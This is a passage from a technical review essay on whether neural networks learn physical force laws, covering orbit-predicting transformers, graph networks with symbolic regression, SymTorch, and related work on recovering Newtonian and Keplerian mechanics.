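Here $f$ is the network, each $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i$ is a pair of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the noise level. The noise trains the network on inputs that resemble its own flawed predictions. Forecasts were best at $\sigma=0.1$. Errors still built up when there was less noise, and more noise left the network too little signal to learn from.

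Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate is large for a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, which moves only 0.2 per step. A predictor that continues the motion in a straight line from two noisy positions, $2\mathbf{r}_i-\mathbf{r}_{i-1}$, has a typical error of $\sqrt5\times0.1\approx0.22$ in each coordinate, which is more than the step itself. Averaging over many positions reduces this error, and fitting an ellipse to a long record does that. So the training that makes regression stable also favors Kepler's method over Newton's.

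To compare regression and classification fairly, Liu and colleagues chose the best noise level for regression and the best number of bins for classification at each training set size. They scored both by the average distance between the generated and true positions over 50 steps, using the center of each predicted bin as the position for classification. Regression had the lower error at every size. Without noise, regression could do worse than the best classification networks when the training set was large, which is consistent with what Vafa and colleagues had found.

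The comparison is a little uneven, because Liu and colleagues don't report results for classification networks trained on noisy contexts, and noise might have helped those networks too.

### Two positions or a hundred

A network with a long context didn't represent force precisely, even with continuous coordinates and stable forecasts. Liu and colleagues then varied the context length, which is the number of past positions the network can use. They reasoned that Newton's law gives the acceleration, so with a short enough time step the last two positions determine the next one.

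They fitted linear probes for the size of the force and its two components, and for the shape of the ellipse. The ellipse quantities were half the longest diameter, half the shortest, and the Laplace-Runge-Lenz vector. When $GM=1$, this vector is the arrow $\mathbf{e}$ in the ellipse equation of the Keplerian predictor. For each quantity they searched all the layers and kept the best $R^2$:

| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
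|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

At lengths in between, the probe scores for the ellipse steadily improved as the context grew, while those for force steadily worsened. (The caption of one figure in the paper has this trend reversed, but the text and the other results agree on the direction given here.) Longer contexts also produced smaller errors in long forecasts.

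Force can be read from both networks, but less precisely from the long-context one. The typical error was about 32% of the normal variation in force in the long-context network, compared with 3% in the short-context network. The larger error still corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.9, so the long-context network retains much of the force information. Liu's blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, describes a "sharp" transition between two kinds of world model, which is hard to reconcile with the gradual change in the paper's appendix.

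The force score also depends heavily on the few moments spent close to the sun. Distance from the sun ranges from 0.1 to 3.6 on these orbits, so the force varies by a factor of about 1,300, and most of that variation comes from close approaches. A score of 0.9 could therefore mean fairly good readings everywhere, or good readings except close to the sun.

### Whether the networks use these quantities

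The probes show what someone can read from the activations, and both sets of quantities are available from two positions. Since $GM$ is always 1, the force per unit of the planet's mass is $-\mathbf{r}/|\mathbf{r}|^3$, which depends only on where the planet is now. The size of the ellipse follows from the current distance $r$ and speed $v$:

$$\frac{1}{L} = \frac{2}{r}-v^2$$

with $L$ half the longest diameter. A network could therefore contain accurate ellipse parameters without having fitted an ellipse to anything. The Kepler network of Liao and Cao received only the current position and velocity, so it had no record of past positions to fit. Yet a probe could read the orbit's energy from it with an $R^2$ of 0.80, and for a given star the energy fixes the size of the ellipse.

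The short-context network also probably doesn't just apply the Newtonian step from the earlier sections. That step works only if the acceleration changes little between observations. On the smallest and most elongated orbits in the data ($L=0.5$, $e=0.8$), the planet comes within 0.1 of the sun. If it is observed at that closest point, $(0.1, 0)$, its true next position is about $(-0.29, 0.29)$, but the Newtonian step gives $(-3.51, 0.29)$ because it applies the very strong force there for the whole interval. A network that predicts such orbits correctly from two positions must be doing something more complicated, even if it does something like the simple step on rounder orbits.

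The short-context and long-context networks do differ, in the direction that Liu and colleagues predicted. But showing that one calculates with forces and the other with ellipses would require changing these quantities inside the networks, as Kantamneni and colleagues (including Liu) did for oscillators. For example, Liu and colleagues could overwrite the ellipse size encoded in the long-context network with the size of another orbit and check whether the predicted positions move to an ellipse of that size.

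The evidence shows even less about the original orbit transformer, because Liu and colleagues examined only its embeddings. The ellipse results come from new networks with continuous coordinates. In the blog post, Liu says that the transformer is learning Kepler's laws, and mentions that he is leaving out the details of tokenization.

### Why an unknown star mass takes a third position

A network trained only on orbits with $GM=1$ can store that number in its weights. The star's mass varied in the original experiment, so the network had to work out $GM$ from each path.

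Suppose a network receives only the two positions $(0.98007, -0.19867)$ and $(1, 0)$, with a time step of 0.2. A planet could pass through both points while orbiting a star with $GM=1$ or one with $GM=2$. The first coordinate of its next position would be about $0.980$ in the first case and about $0.940$ in the second. The network gets the same input in both cases, so it has to give the same output, and it can't be right about both. The planet's speed is some evidence of the star's mass, since planets around heavier stars tend to move faster, but it doesn't determine the mass because the orbits have different shapes.

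The position one step earlier does settle it. Around the lighter star the planet was at about $(0.921, -0.389)$, and around the heavier one at about $(0.882, -0.381)$. With three successive positions $\mathbf{r}_0$, $\mathbf{r}_1$ and $\mathbf{r}_2$, a predictor can measure how sharply the path bends and calculate

$$GM \approx \frac{|\mathbf{r}_1|^2\,\big|\mathbf{r}_2-2\mathbf{r}_1+\mathbf{r}_0\big|}{d^2}$$

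where $d$ is the time step. It can then use this value to predict the next position.

A context of two would also fail on the original data because of how its sequences are laid out. They list up to ten planets in turn, so the last two entries usually belong to different planets, and covering three positions of the same planet could take a window of about 30 entries. A short window would also miss the token that gives the time step, which is at the start of the sequence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the setup to a single time step.

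### How much physics is in the number two

Liu and colleagues say that their inductive biases don't need to contain much knowledge of the law. This is fair for two of them. In almost any system of moving bodies, nearby positions should have similar representations, and small errors should not ruin predictions. The idea that recent events matter more than earlier ones is also quite general.

Limiting the context to exactly two positions builds part of Newton's mechanics into the network, because it assumes that the motion follows a second-order equation, in which the present position and velocity fix the acceleration. If forces set velocities directly, one position would be enough. The choice also assumes that no hidden quantity, such as the star's mass, differs between systems. The network still has to learn from the data that the pull points toward the star and weakens with the square of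 the distance.

A researcher who didn't know the law couldn't have chosen a context of two by looking for the best forecasts, because longer contexts give better forecasts. The researcher might instead find the number by training networks on clean data, measuring only their single-step errors, and looking for the shortest context beyond which extra positions no longer reduce the error. With short time steps and $GM$ fixed, the error should drop steeply from one position to two and then level off. If $GM$ varies from star to star, it should level off at three. Liu and colleagues don't report a search of this kind, and noise in real measurements would make the leveling-off point harder to see.

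Liu doesn't recommend a hard limit on context length either. He argues in the blog post that networks also need long contexts, for example to keep a generated video consistent. He suggests biasing only some attention heads toward the recent past, and training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones where fitting an ellipse fails. He also thinks world models are not unique, much as people can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations. I think this is the right reading of the long-context result, because Kepler's method is a correct solution if the only task is to continue a single planet's orbit.

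### Changes that keep the bins and the full context

Christou and colleagues tried less drastic changes to training on planetary orbits. They kept the 7,000 bins and the full context, and trained transformers on 100,000 simulated pairs of bodies, with the heavier one as the star. In one version, the network also had to output the planet's angular momentum during training, which is constant under Kepler's second law, though the labels also included the masses.

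The networks received 32 time steps and forecast the next 128. Over five training runs, adding the angular momentum task reduced the mean squared position error from 0.86 to 0.14, and the error fell in every run. When the extra task used a quantity that isn't conserved, the average error was 2.02, but the error was lower with angular momentum in only three of the five runs. The results are consistent with long-context networks predicting better when they track the properties of the orbit, but they don't show that the networks fit ellipses.

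Another version used positions relative to the star and a training task that comes closer to temporal locality. The network had to predict how its activations for a planet would change from one time step to the next, given how far the planet moved. This encourages the network to relate successive positions while still letting it use older ones.

Christou and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on 25 force labels per orbit for the planets of our solar system. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match. The average was 0.34 for the plain transformer and 0.54 for the version with relative positions and the temporal task. When they doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, the averages fell to 0.27 and 0.41.

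These force results come from a single pretraining run, and fine-tuning may have damaged what the networks represented. A cosine of 0.54 still corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees. A network could get a perfect score by predicting only the direction to the star, without representing how gravity weakens with distance.

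## Extracting force laws from graph networks

Changes to training moved transformers somewhat toward learning forces, but nobody extracted a formula from them. Cranmer and colleagues extracted formulas from a graph network, whose parts resemble the steps of a Newtonian calculation, by running symbolic regression on one of those parts. Cranmer, Xu and colleagues had tried an earlier version of the method on groups of six bodies and on a hanging string in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019).

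### A message for each pair

The graph network predicts a particle's acceleration in three steps, each with a counterpart in Newton's mechanics:

| Step | Graph network | Newtonian mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair | message $\mathbf{e}_{ij}=\phi^e(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{v}_j)$ | force $\mathbf{f}_{ij}$ on $i$ from $j$ |
| Sum over the other particles | $\bar{\mathbf{e}}_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{e}_{ij}$ | net force $\mathbf{F}_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{f}_{ij}$ |
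| Update | $\hat{\mathbf{a}}_i=\phi^v(\mathbf{v}_i,\bar{\mathbf{e}}_i)$ | $\mathbf{a}_i=\mathbf{F}_i/m_i$ |

As before, $\mathbf{v}_i$ lists the properties of particle $i$. The researchers train the small networks $\phi^e$ and $\phi^v$ together to match the true accelerations, without giving them any force values.

### Why messages match forces only up to a linear transformation

Suppose that the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbors, and ignore mass for the moment, so that the output is simply the net force. With a single neighbor $j$, the sum contains one message, and

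$$\mathbf{f}_{ij} = \phi^v(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{e}_{ij})$$

With several neighbors, the output has to be the sum of the separate forces:

$$\sum_j \mathbf{f}_{ij} = \phi^v\Big(\mathbf{v}_i,\ \sum_j\mathbf{e}_{ij}\Big)$$

Put the first equation into the second:

$$\sum_j \phi^v(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{e}_{ij}) = \phi^v\Big(\mathbf{v}_i,\ \sum_j\mathbf{e}_{ij}\Big)$$

So $\phi^v$ gives the same answer whether it processes the messages one at a time and adds the results, or adds the messages and processes the total. A continuous function with this property is linear, which means that it multiplies the message by some matrix $A_i$. If the message has as many components as the force, and the matrix has an inverse, then

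$$\mathbf{e}_{ij} = A_i^{-1}\,\mathbf{f}_{ij}$$

Training does not favor one matrix over another. For example, a network could send the force $(3, 4)$ as the message $(3, 4)$. It could also send the sum and difference of those components, $(7, -1)$, and $\phi^v$ could recover the force by taking half the sum and half the difference of the two numbers. The two networks would make identical predictions, so no amount of data could show which message is the "real" force. At best, a researcher will find that each component of a message is a weighted sum of the force's components.

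The matrix can also depend on the receiving particle $i$. In particular, $\phi^e$ can divide by the particle's mass and send an acceleration, so that $\phi^v$ doesn't have to divide. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) gives this as the reason the receiving particle's mass $m_1$ is missing from its formulas for gravity-like forces. The published formulas for springs and charges also lack $m_1$, but for a different reason. Those forces don't depend on mass, so the message is the force and $\phi^v$ has to divide by $m_1$. In each case the network seems to have learned the version of the message that doesn't need $m_1$.

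The derivation assumes the network works for any number of neighbors, but training doesn't guarantee that. In a four-particle simulation, every particle receives exactly three messages, so $\phi^e$ can add the same constant $\mathbf{b}$ to every message as long as $\phi^v$ subtracts $3\mathbf{b}$ from the total. Such constants appear in the recovered formulas, and Cranmer and colleagues allow for them when they compare a formula with the true law.

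### Keeping the messages small

The argument also holds only if the message has no more components than the force. With more components, the matrix has no inverse, and many different messages produce the same acceleration. For example, if the force acts along a line and $\phi^v$ adds the two components of each message, the network could send a force of 3 as $(1, 2)$ or as $(103, -100)$. If the extra 102 in the first component came from, say, the sender's position, that component would mostly track position, and a formula fitted to it would not be the force law.

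Wide messages also allow the network to compute the forces outside the message function $\phi^e$. The 2019 paper describes a network in which $\phi^e$ passes along the sender's properties and $\phi^v$ calculates and adds all the forces. This can work for a fixed number of bodies, but the messages then contain no forces.

Cranmer and colleagues compared four ways of training the same kind of network:

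- **Standard.** Each message has 100 components, with no restriction.
- **Bottleneck.** Each message has two components in two dimensions and three in three dimensions.
- **L1 penalty.** Each message has 100 components, but training adds 0.01 times their average absolute size to the error. A component that doesn't help prediction costs something and brings no benefit, so training pushes it toward zero.
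- **KL penalty.** The network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each of 100 components, and then draws the component at random from a normal distribution with those values. The penalty is $\frac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-\log\sigma^2)$, which is smallest when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, that is, when the component is pure noise. A component can carry information only at a price.

### How closely the messages followed the forces

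The researchers ran 10,000 simulations of 1,000 time steps for each system. Masses varied widely, and charges were $+1$ or $-1$.

To compare messages with forces, the researchers took the two or three message components that varied most, depending on the dimension, and tried to predict each one from a weighted sum of the true force components. An ordinary probe would instead predict the forces from the messages. A low $R^2$ here means that the message contains a lot besides a linear mixture of forces, but it may still contain information about force.

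The table gives the $R^2$ of this fit. A check mark means that symbolic regression recovered the force law from the messages.

| System | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 ✓ | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 ✓ | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| $1/r$ force, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.796 ✓ |
| $1/r$ force, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.332 ✓ |
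| $1/r^2$ force, 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 ✓ | 0.990 ✓ | 0.770 |
| $1/r^2$ force, 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 ✓ | 0.977 ✓ | 0.214 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.883 ✓ |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.214 ✓ |

Prediction error barely reflects these differences. On two-dimensional springs, the standard, bottleneck and L1 networks had similar test errors of 0.047, 0.046 and 0.045, but their messages fitted the force with an $R^2$ of 0.032, 1.000 and 1.000.

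The review *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) says that symbolic regression can turn sparse messages into a readable law, and credits "the inherent interpretability of vector messages as forces". I think "inherent" is wrong, because the vector messages in standard networks were useless for this purpose. Messages can be read as forces mainly because their size is restricted.

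The bottleneck networks recovered all eight laws in the table. The L1 networks recovered six and failed completely on charges, where their messages had almost no linear relation to the force. They predicted the charges' accelerations about as well as the bottleneck networks did, so they must have calculated the motion some other way, perhaps with more components than the comparison included. The paper doesn't explain this failure, and its claim that the L1 messages had the highest correlations with the forces contradicts its own table.

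The check marks for KL are less reliable. The KL network yielded the correct law for three-dimensional springs despite an $R^2$ of 0.214, but not for the two-dimensional $1/r^2$ force, where $R^2$ was 0.770. Elsewhere in the paper, a failed formula for the three-dimensional springs, $0.57\Delta y+0.32\Delta z$, omits the distance. The researchers used one search program for the table and another for the formulas in the text, so the result may depend on the program. The KL networks also predicted badly, with a test error of 1.7 on two-dimensional springs.

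The table leaves out two of the six kinds of force. For the one that vanishes at short range, the paper prints a formula from an L1 network:

$$\phi^e_1 \approx \begin{cases}0.15\,r\,\Delta y+0.19\,r\,\Delta x & \text{if } r>2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\ \ -\ 0.038$$

Here $\phi^e_1$ is the message component that varies most, and $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the displacements between the particles. The formula includes the cutoff at distance 2 and a force that grows as $r^2$ beyond it. This agrees with the paper's main text, but the appendix defines the force by an energy of $(r-1)^2$, which would make the force proportional to $r-1$. One of the two descriptions must be wrong, and if the main text is wrong, so is the recovered formula. The paper gives no force formula for the sixth system, springs with friction.

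A good fit here is stronger evidence of what the network uses than a good probe score was for the transformers, because information from other particles can reach a particle's prediction only through the messages. If a message has only two components and both are mixtures of the force, the network is using the force.

### From recorded messages to a formula

The fits above need the true forces. Symbolic distillation doesn't, and goes like this:

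1. **Record the messages.** Run the trained network and save the inputs to $\phi^e$ and the value of one message component for 5,000 pairs of particles. Cranmer and colleagues used the component that varied most, or the one with the largest KL penalty in the KL networks.
2. **Simplify the inputs.** Replace the two positions with $\Delta x$, $\Delta y$ (and $\Delta z$) and the distance $r$. Keep the masses and charges.
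3. **Generate formulas.** The search program starts with several separate populations of random formulas. It stores each formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. The formula $m_2\Delta x+3$, for example, has five nodes: $m_2$, $\Delta x$, 3, a multiplication and an addition.
4. **Let them compete.** The program repeatedly picks a few formulas at random from a population, usually two, and compares them on accuracy and simplicity. The better one usually wins. The program copies the winner and changes the copy, by altering, adding or deleting a node or by swapping a branch with another good formula.
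5. **Tidy up.** After each round, the program simplifies formulas (so that $x+x+x$ becomes $3x$) and adjusts their constants to fit the data. Some formulas move between populations.
6. **Keep the best of each length.** The output is a list with the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity, which is roughly the number of nodes, with extra weight for operations such as exponentials.
7. **Choose one.** A longer formula almost always fits at least slightly better, so the researcher needs a rule for when to stop.

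Cranmer and colleagues' rule looks at how much the error falls for each unit of added complexity. If $E_k$ is the error of the $k$-th formula on the list and $c_k$ its complexity, they pick the formula with the highest

$$\text{score}_k = -\frac{\log E_k-\log E_{k-1}}{c_k-c_{k-1}}$$

Steps 3 to 5 follow *SymTorch*'s description of the program PySR. The formulas printed in the original paper come from Eureqa, an older program that works similarly.

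In the full method, the researcher also distills $\phi^v$, replaces both small networks with their formulas, and refits the constants to the original data. For the particle systems, the paper reports formulas only for $\phi^e$. These recover the force between two particles up to mixing, but not the complete rule for acceleration. The paper doesn't report how accurate the predictions would be with the formula in place of $\phi^e$.

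### Finding the inverse-square law

The list below comes from a bottleneck network trained on the two-dimensional $1/r^2$ force. I calculated the scores from the printed errors and left out two very short formulas.

| Complexity | Formula for $\phi^e_1$ | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0148$ | 1570 | |
| 6 | $-7.32\,\Delta y/r$ | 1521 | 0.02 |
| 8 | $-184\,\Delta y/r^2$ | 914 | 0.25 |
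| 12 | $-142\,m_2\Delta y/r^3$ | 160 | 0.44 |
| 14 | $(2.78-152\,m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ | 131 | 0.10 |
| 16 | $(31.6\,\Delta x-152\,m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ | 69 | 0.32 |
| 18 | $(3.61+20.9\,\Delta x-154\,m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ | 42 | 0.25 |
| 20 | $(6.07+19.9\,m_2\Delta x-154\,m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ | 18.4 | 0.42 |
| 22 | $0.162+(5.62+20.3\,m_2\Delta x-153\,m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ | 18.0 | 0.01 |

The $r^3$ is consistent with an inverse-square force. The arrow from one particle to the other, $(\Delta x,\Delta y)$, has length $r$, so dividing it by $r$ gives an arrow of length one in the same direction. Dividing again by $r^2$ gives $(\Delta x,\Delta y)/r^3$, and multiplying by $m_2$ gives the true acceleration.

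Apart from the small constant 6.07, the formula of complexity 20 is a weighted sum of the two components of that acceleration, with weights 19.9 and $-154$. Suppose the other particle has mass 2 and sits at a displacement of $(3, 4)$, so that $r=5$ and $r^3=125$. The acceleration toward it is $(0.048, 0.064)$. Without the constant, the message component is

$$19.9\times0.048-154\times0.064\approx-8.90$$

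At twice the distance, with a displacement of $(6, 8)$, it is $-2.23$, a quarter as much, as the inverse-square law requires.

One component isn't enough to recover the acceleration, because many pairs of numbers give the same weighted sum. The network has a second component with different weights. The paper doesn't print them, but suppose they were 150 and 20. The second component would then be $150\times0.048+20\times0.064=8.48$. Now there are two equations in two unknowns,

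$$19.9\,a_x-154\,a_y=-8.90 \qquad\qquad 150\,a_x+20\,a_y=8.48$$

and the solution is $(0.048, 0.064)$ again. $\phi^v$ has to do something equivalent to get from the messages to the acceleration.

But the formula of complexity 12 scores higher under the rule than the formula of complexity 20 (0.435 against 0.416). It has the right dependence on mass and distance, but it omits $\Delta x$, and its error is almost nine times as large. A physicist who already knew the inverse-square law would recognize it in either formula, but someone who didn't might conclude from the shorter one that the pull acts only along the $y$ axis, at least until they had distilled the other component.

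Other recovered formulas are just as recognizable once their terms are collected. For two-dimensional springs, the formula from an L1 network is $(0.60\Delta x+1.36\Delta y)(r-1)/r$, ignoring a tiny constant and a small difference in one coefficient. This is a linear combination of the components of a force proportional to $r-1$, as expected for springs with a natural length of 1. For the $1/r$ force, the formula from the 2019 network is $(0.46\,m_2\Delta y-1.55\,m_2\Delta x)/r^2$. The extra power of $r$ in the denominator again comes from the unit vector that gives the force its direction.

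### Energies instead of forces

In the Hamiltonian form of mechanics, a single function $\mathcal{H}$, the total energy, determines the motion. If $\mathbf{q}$ stands for the positions and $\mathbf{p}$ for the momenta (mass times velocity), then

$$\frac{d\mathbf{q}}{dt}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{H}}{\partial\mathbf{p}} \qquad\qquad \frac{d\mathbf{p}}{dt}=-\frac{\partial\mathcal{H}}{\partial\mathbf{q}}$$

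Cranmer and colleagues built a version of the graph network that outputs energies and gets the motion from these equations. One small network computes an energy for each particle, another computes an energy for each pair, and the total is their sum:

$$\mathcal{H}=\sum_i\mathcal{H}_{\text{self}}(\mathbf{v}_i)+\sum_{i,j}\mathcal{H}_{\text{pair}}(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{v}_j)$$

For gravity, $\mathcal{H}_{\text{self}}$ should become the kinetic energy and $\mathcal{H}_{\text{pair}}$ the gravitational energy of the pair.

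This design avoids the mixing problem. The energy of a pair is a single number, so it has no components to mix, and the message already has the smallest possible size. A different ambiguity takes its place. The equations use only the rate at which the energy changes with position and momentum, so the network can add any amount that depends only on fixed properties such as charge. For charged particles, symbolic regression on $\mathcal{H}_{\text{pair}}$ returned

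$$\frac{0.0019\,q_1q_2}{r}-0.0112-0.00143\,q_1-0.00112\,q_1q_2$$

Only the first term depends on position, and it has the correct form. The other three do not affect the motion. The L1 networks had failed on this system.

Compared with the L1 networks, these networks had a much lower test error on three-dimensional springs (0.010 against 0.090) and a much higher one on three-dimensional charges (3.5 against 0.94). The paper says that the method can extract the energy for every system it tested, but it prints only the formula for charges. The claim can't be strictly true for the springs with friction, because friction drains energy while the equations above keep $\mathcal{H}$ constant.

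### SymTorch

In February 2026, Tan and colleagues released SymTorch, a package that automates symbolic distillation for networks written in PyTorch, a standard programming library. The user marks part of a network, and the package records that part's inputs and outputs, runs PySR on them, and can replace the part with the chosen formula. The rest of the network can then continue training with the formula in place.

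They repeated the particle experiments on four forces, with four particles in two dimensions. The repetition isn't independent, because Miles Cranmer led the original work and its code generated the data. But they distilled two message components per network instead of one, and they added a fifth training method, pruning. Pruning gradually switches off the message components that vary least, and finishes about two thirds of the way through training.

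The table gives the average test error and the number of message components (out of two) for which the researchers judged the formula to have the correct form. The last column is the standard deviation of the true accelerations.

| Force | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL | Pruning | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | 18.20 (0) | 19.12 (2) | 18.06 (1) | 39.80 (0) | 19.40 (2) | 238 |
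| $1/r$ | 0.26 (1) | 0.25 (2) | 0.32 (2) | 15.40 (0) | 0.28 (2) | 9.4 |
| $1/r^2$ | 24.07 (1) | 25.25 (2) | 21.67 (1) | 57.80 (2) | 23.77 (2) | 314 |
| Springs | 0.24 (2) | 0.16 (2) | 0.20 (2) | 7.29 (2) | 0.23 (2) | 7.5 |

The main result was confirmed. Bottleneck networks gave the correct form every time, and so did pruning. L1 again performed poorly on charges. The standard networks did better than in 2020, when they recovered no laws. This time four of eight components were correct, though both spring formulas contained only $\Delta y$.

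The KL network for springs has an error almost as large as the spread of the accelerations, so it can hardly have predicted anything, yet both of its message formulas counted as correct. This shows that a formula extracted from a network can count as correct even when the network fails at prediction, the easiest test.

"Correct form" is a generous standard. One of the formulas that Tan and colleagues list as a success, from an L1 network trained on the $1/r^2$ force, is

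$$\frac{m_2(\Delta y+0.435+\Delta x)}{r^3}$$

If the other particle is at a displacement of $(1, 0)$, the extra 0.435 raises the message by 43.5%. Distances of about this size are common in the simulations, so the error isn't negligible. Several other successes contain only $\Delta x$ or only $\Delta y$. This is harmless if one message carries the $x$ component of the force and the other carries the $y$ component, as happened for the bottleneck network on charges. But if both messages contain only $\Delta y$, the $x$ component is missing.

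The best pruning result, for the $1/r^2$ force, is cleaner. The rule picked a formula proportional to $m_2(\Delta x+0.59\Delta y)/r^3$, which has the correct law and includes both directions. The choice was again close, since by my calculation from the printed errors this formula scored 0.35 and a shorter one with equal weights on $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ scored 0.34.

Tan and colleagues describe pruning until the number of components "matches that of the system". Someone has to supply that number, even though they say the researcher doesn't need to know the dimension of the system beforehand. The L1 penalty doesn't require the number, but it was less reliable.

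### Would it work if nobody knew the law?

A skeptic could say that these researchers found the right formulas because they knew what to look for. The choice of message component is not where this objection bites. Picking the component that varies most is a mechanical rule, and it works without the true forces. Knowledge of the answer comes in at other points:

- The bottleneck networks need the dimension of the force.
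- Cranmer and colleagues justify their scoring rule partly by its success at recovering known equations, and the two narrow decisions above suggest that a slightly different rule would often pick a different formula.
- A person compares the result with the true law and decides which extra terms to overlook.

The last point would cause the most trouble with an unknown law, as another experiment by Tan and colleagues shows. They had a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, add pairs of three-digit numbers, and used symbolic regression to describe its answers. The candidates included the correct formula, $x_0+x_1$, but the scoring rule ranked a much longer one, with a sine and several divisions, above it. The researchers could interpret the extra terms as systematic errors by the model because they know how addition works. With an unknown force, the same terms could be part of the law,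 an error by the network, or an accident of the search.

When the force law is unknown, the researcher would need other ways to check the extracted formula. The researcher should fix the operations, the penalty and the scoring rule before seeing any formula. The researcher can choose the message size from the data by shrinking the message and watching the prediction error, as the 2019 paper suggests. A force in three dimensions should need three components. The researcher can also train several networks from different random starting weights. If the networks have learned the same law, their formulas should agree after a linear transformation, which can be checked without knowing the law. Within one network, the message components should depend on mass and distance in the same way and differ only in their weights. A formula in which one component falls as $1/r^2$ and another as $1/r^3$ would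 be suspect, unless the force depends on direction.

In the simplest trial, one team would write a simulator with an unfamiliar law, and another would submit a formula for that law before learning the answer. Neither Cranmer and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues report such a trial.

Choosing a graph network involves a guess about the unknown system. Shi et al. (2023), in *Learning Symbolic Models for Graph-Structured Physical Mechanism*, reduce the guesswork by automatically searching for the pattern of messages and sums. They tested this on known physical systems and on pedestrian movements, which have no true formula.

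Networks can also be checked against real experiments. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, studied plastic particles about a hundredth of a millimeter wide, floating in an electrically charged gas. Nobody has an exact law for the forces between such particles. Each one trails a wake of charged atoms, so the forces two particles exert on each other may not be equal and opposite. The researchers filmed 9 to 18 particles at a time and trained three small networks together, one each for the force between a pair, the force from the surroundings, and the drag of the gas. The sum of the three matched the measured accelerations with an $R^2$ above 0.99 on new data.

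Yu and colleagues warn that this score tests only the sum of the forces, so it would be just as high if one network had learned a force that was too strong and another had canceled the excess. They therefore estimated each particle's mass in two ways. One estimate comes from the drag network, because drag depends on a particle's diameter. The other comes from the pair network, because according to theory two particles at the same height push each other equally hard, so the ratio of their accelerations is the inverse ratio of their masses. The two estimates agreed, which would be very unlikely if either network had learned the wrong force.

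This check relied on other physics instead of a known law, including the formula for drag and the expectation of equal forces at equal heights. Yu and colleagues fitted a standard approximation to the learned forces rather than extracting a new formula. In this approximation, the repulsion between charges fades quickly with distance, and the learned forces deviated from it systematically. They also found that the distance over which the repulsion fades grew with particle size, although in the usual theory it depends only on the gas.

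## How much of the law the architecture supplies

The networks of Yu and colleagues could have learned unequal forces between two particles, but not a force that depends on three particles at once, because their design only adds up forces between pairs. A built-in assumption is a restriction like this, which holds for every function the network can learn, whatever the data. Weaker assumptions, like the smooth coordinates and short contexts that Liu and colleagues gave their transformers, only make some functions easier to learn than others.

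The assumptions below run roughly from weak to strong:

| Built-in assumption | What the network can't express |
|---|---|
| Small bottleneck | A system that needs more numbers than the bottleneck holds |
| Pairwise forces that add | A pull between two bodies that changes when a third comes near |
| Second-order dynamics | A position that changes at some rate other than the velocity |
| Equal and opposite forces | A push without an equal push back |
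| Rotational symmetry | A force that is stronger in one direction of space than in another |
| Energy conservation | Friction |

A strong assumption doesn't always include the weaker ones. For example, a network that conserves energy may still allow forces among three bodies.

### Sun-centered angles from a two-number bottleneck

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) tried to assume as little physics as possible in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*. In their network, SciNet, one part compresses observations into a few numbers, and a second part makes predictions from those numbers alone.

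In the astronomy test, SciNet receives the directions of the sun and Mars as seen from Earth on one date, and predicts both directions up to 50 weeks ahead. The bottleneck holds two numbers, and each can change only by a fixed weekly amount that the network learns. Iten and colleagues simulated 3,665 weekly observations from Copernicus's lifetime, with Earth and Mars moving in circles at constant speed.

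The typical error was below 0.4% of a full circle, or about 1.4 degrees. The two numbers were linear combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the sun, although SciNet had received only angles seen from Earth.

The fixed weekly step explains much of this result. Seen from the sun, Earth advances 6.9 degrees every week and Mars 3.7. The angle of Mars seen from Earth can't grow by a fixed amount, because Mars sometimes reverses its motion across the sky. Earth's sun-centered angle was also practically in the input, because Earth's direction from the sun is exactly opposite to the sun's direction from Earth. SciNet's main achievement was finding the sun-centered angle of Mars, which depends on the relative sizes of the two orbits.

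On its actual elliptical orbit, Mars gets up to about 11 degrees ahead of or behind where a steady pace would put it. But the line from the Sun to Mars sweeps out area at a constant rate, by Kepler's second law, so the same restriction might lead SciNet to that area instead.

Some of these assumptions can be left for the network to learn. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeats the test with a network that learns its own rule for how the two numbers change, and in the learned rule each changes at a constant rate. A network can also learn how many of the bottleneck's numbers to use. When Iten and colleagues gave SciNet a bottleneck of three numbers for a damped pendulum, it used one for the damping and one for the strength of the restoring force, and kept the third nearly constant.

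### Newton's law from the real solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues assumed much more and recovered a force law. They extended the graph-network method of Cranmer and colleagues from simulated particles to the real solar system. Their data give the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the sun, the planets, and the moons heavier than $10^{18}$ kilograms) at 30-minute intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained on the first 30 years and validated on the last three.

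The data came from HORIZONS, a NASA service that calculates positions from a gravitational model fitted to observations. The positions are therefore those of the real solar system, but much smoother than raw telescope measurements. Lemos and colleagues describe the data as noisy, but the test was easier than it would have been with raw observations such as Tycho Brahe's.

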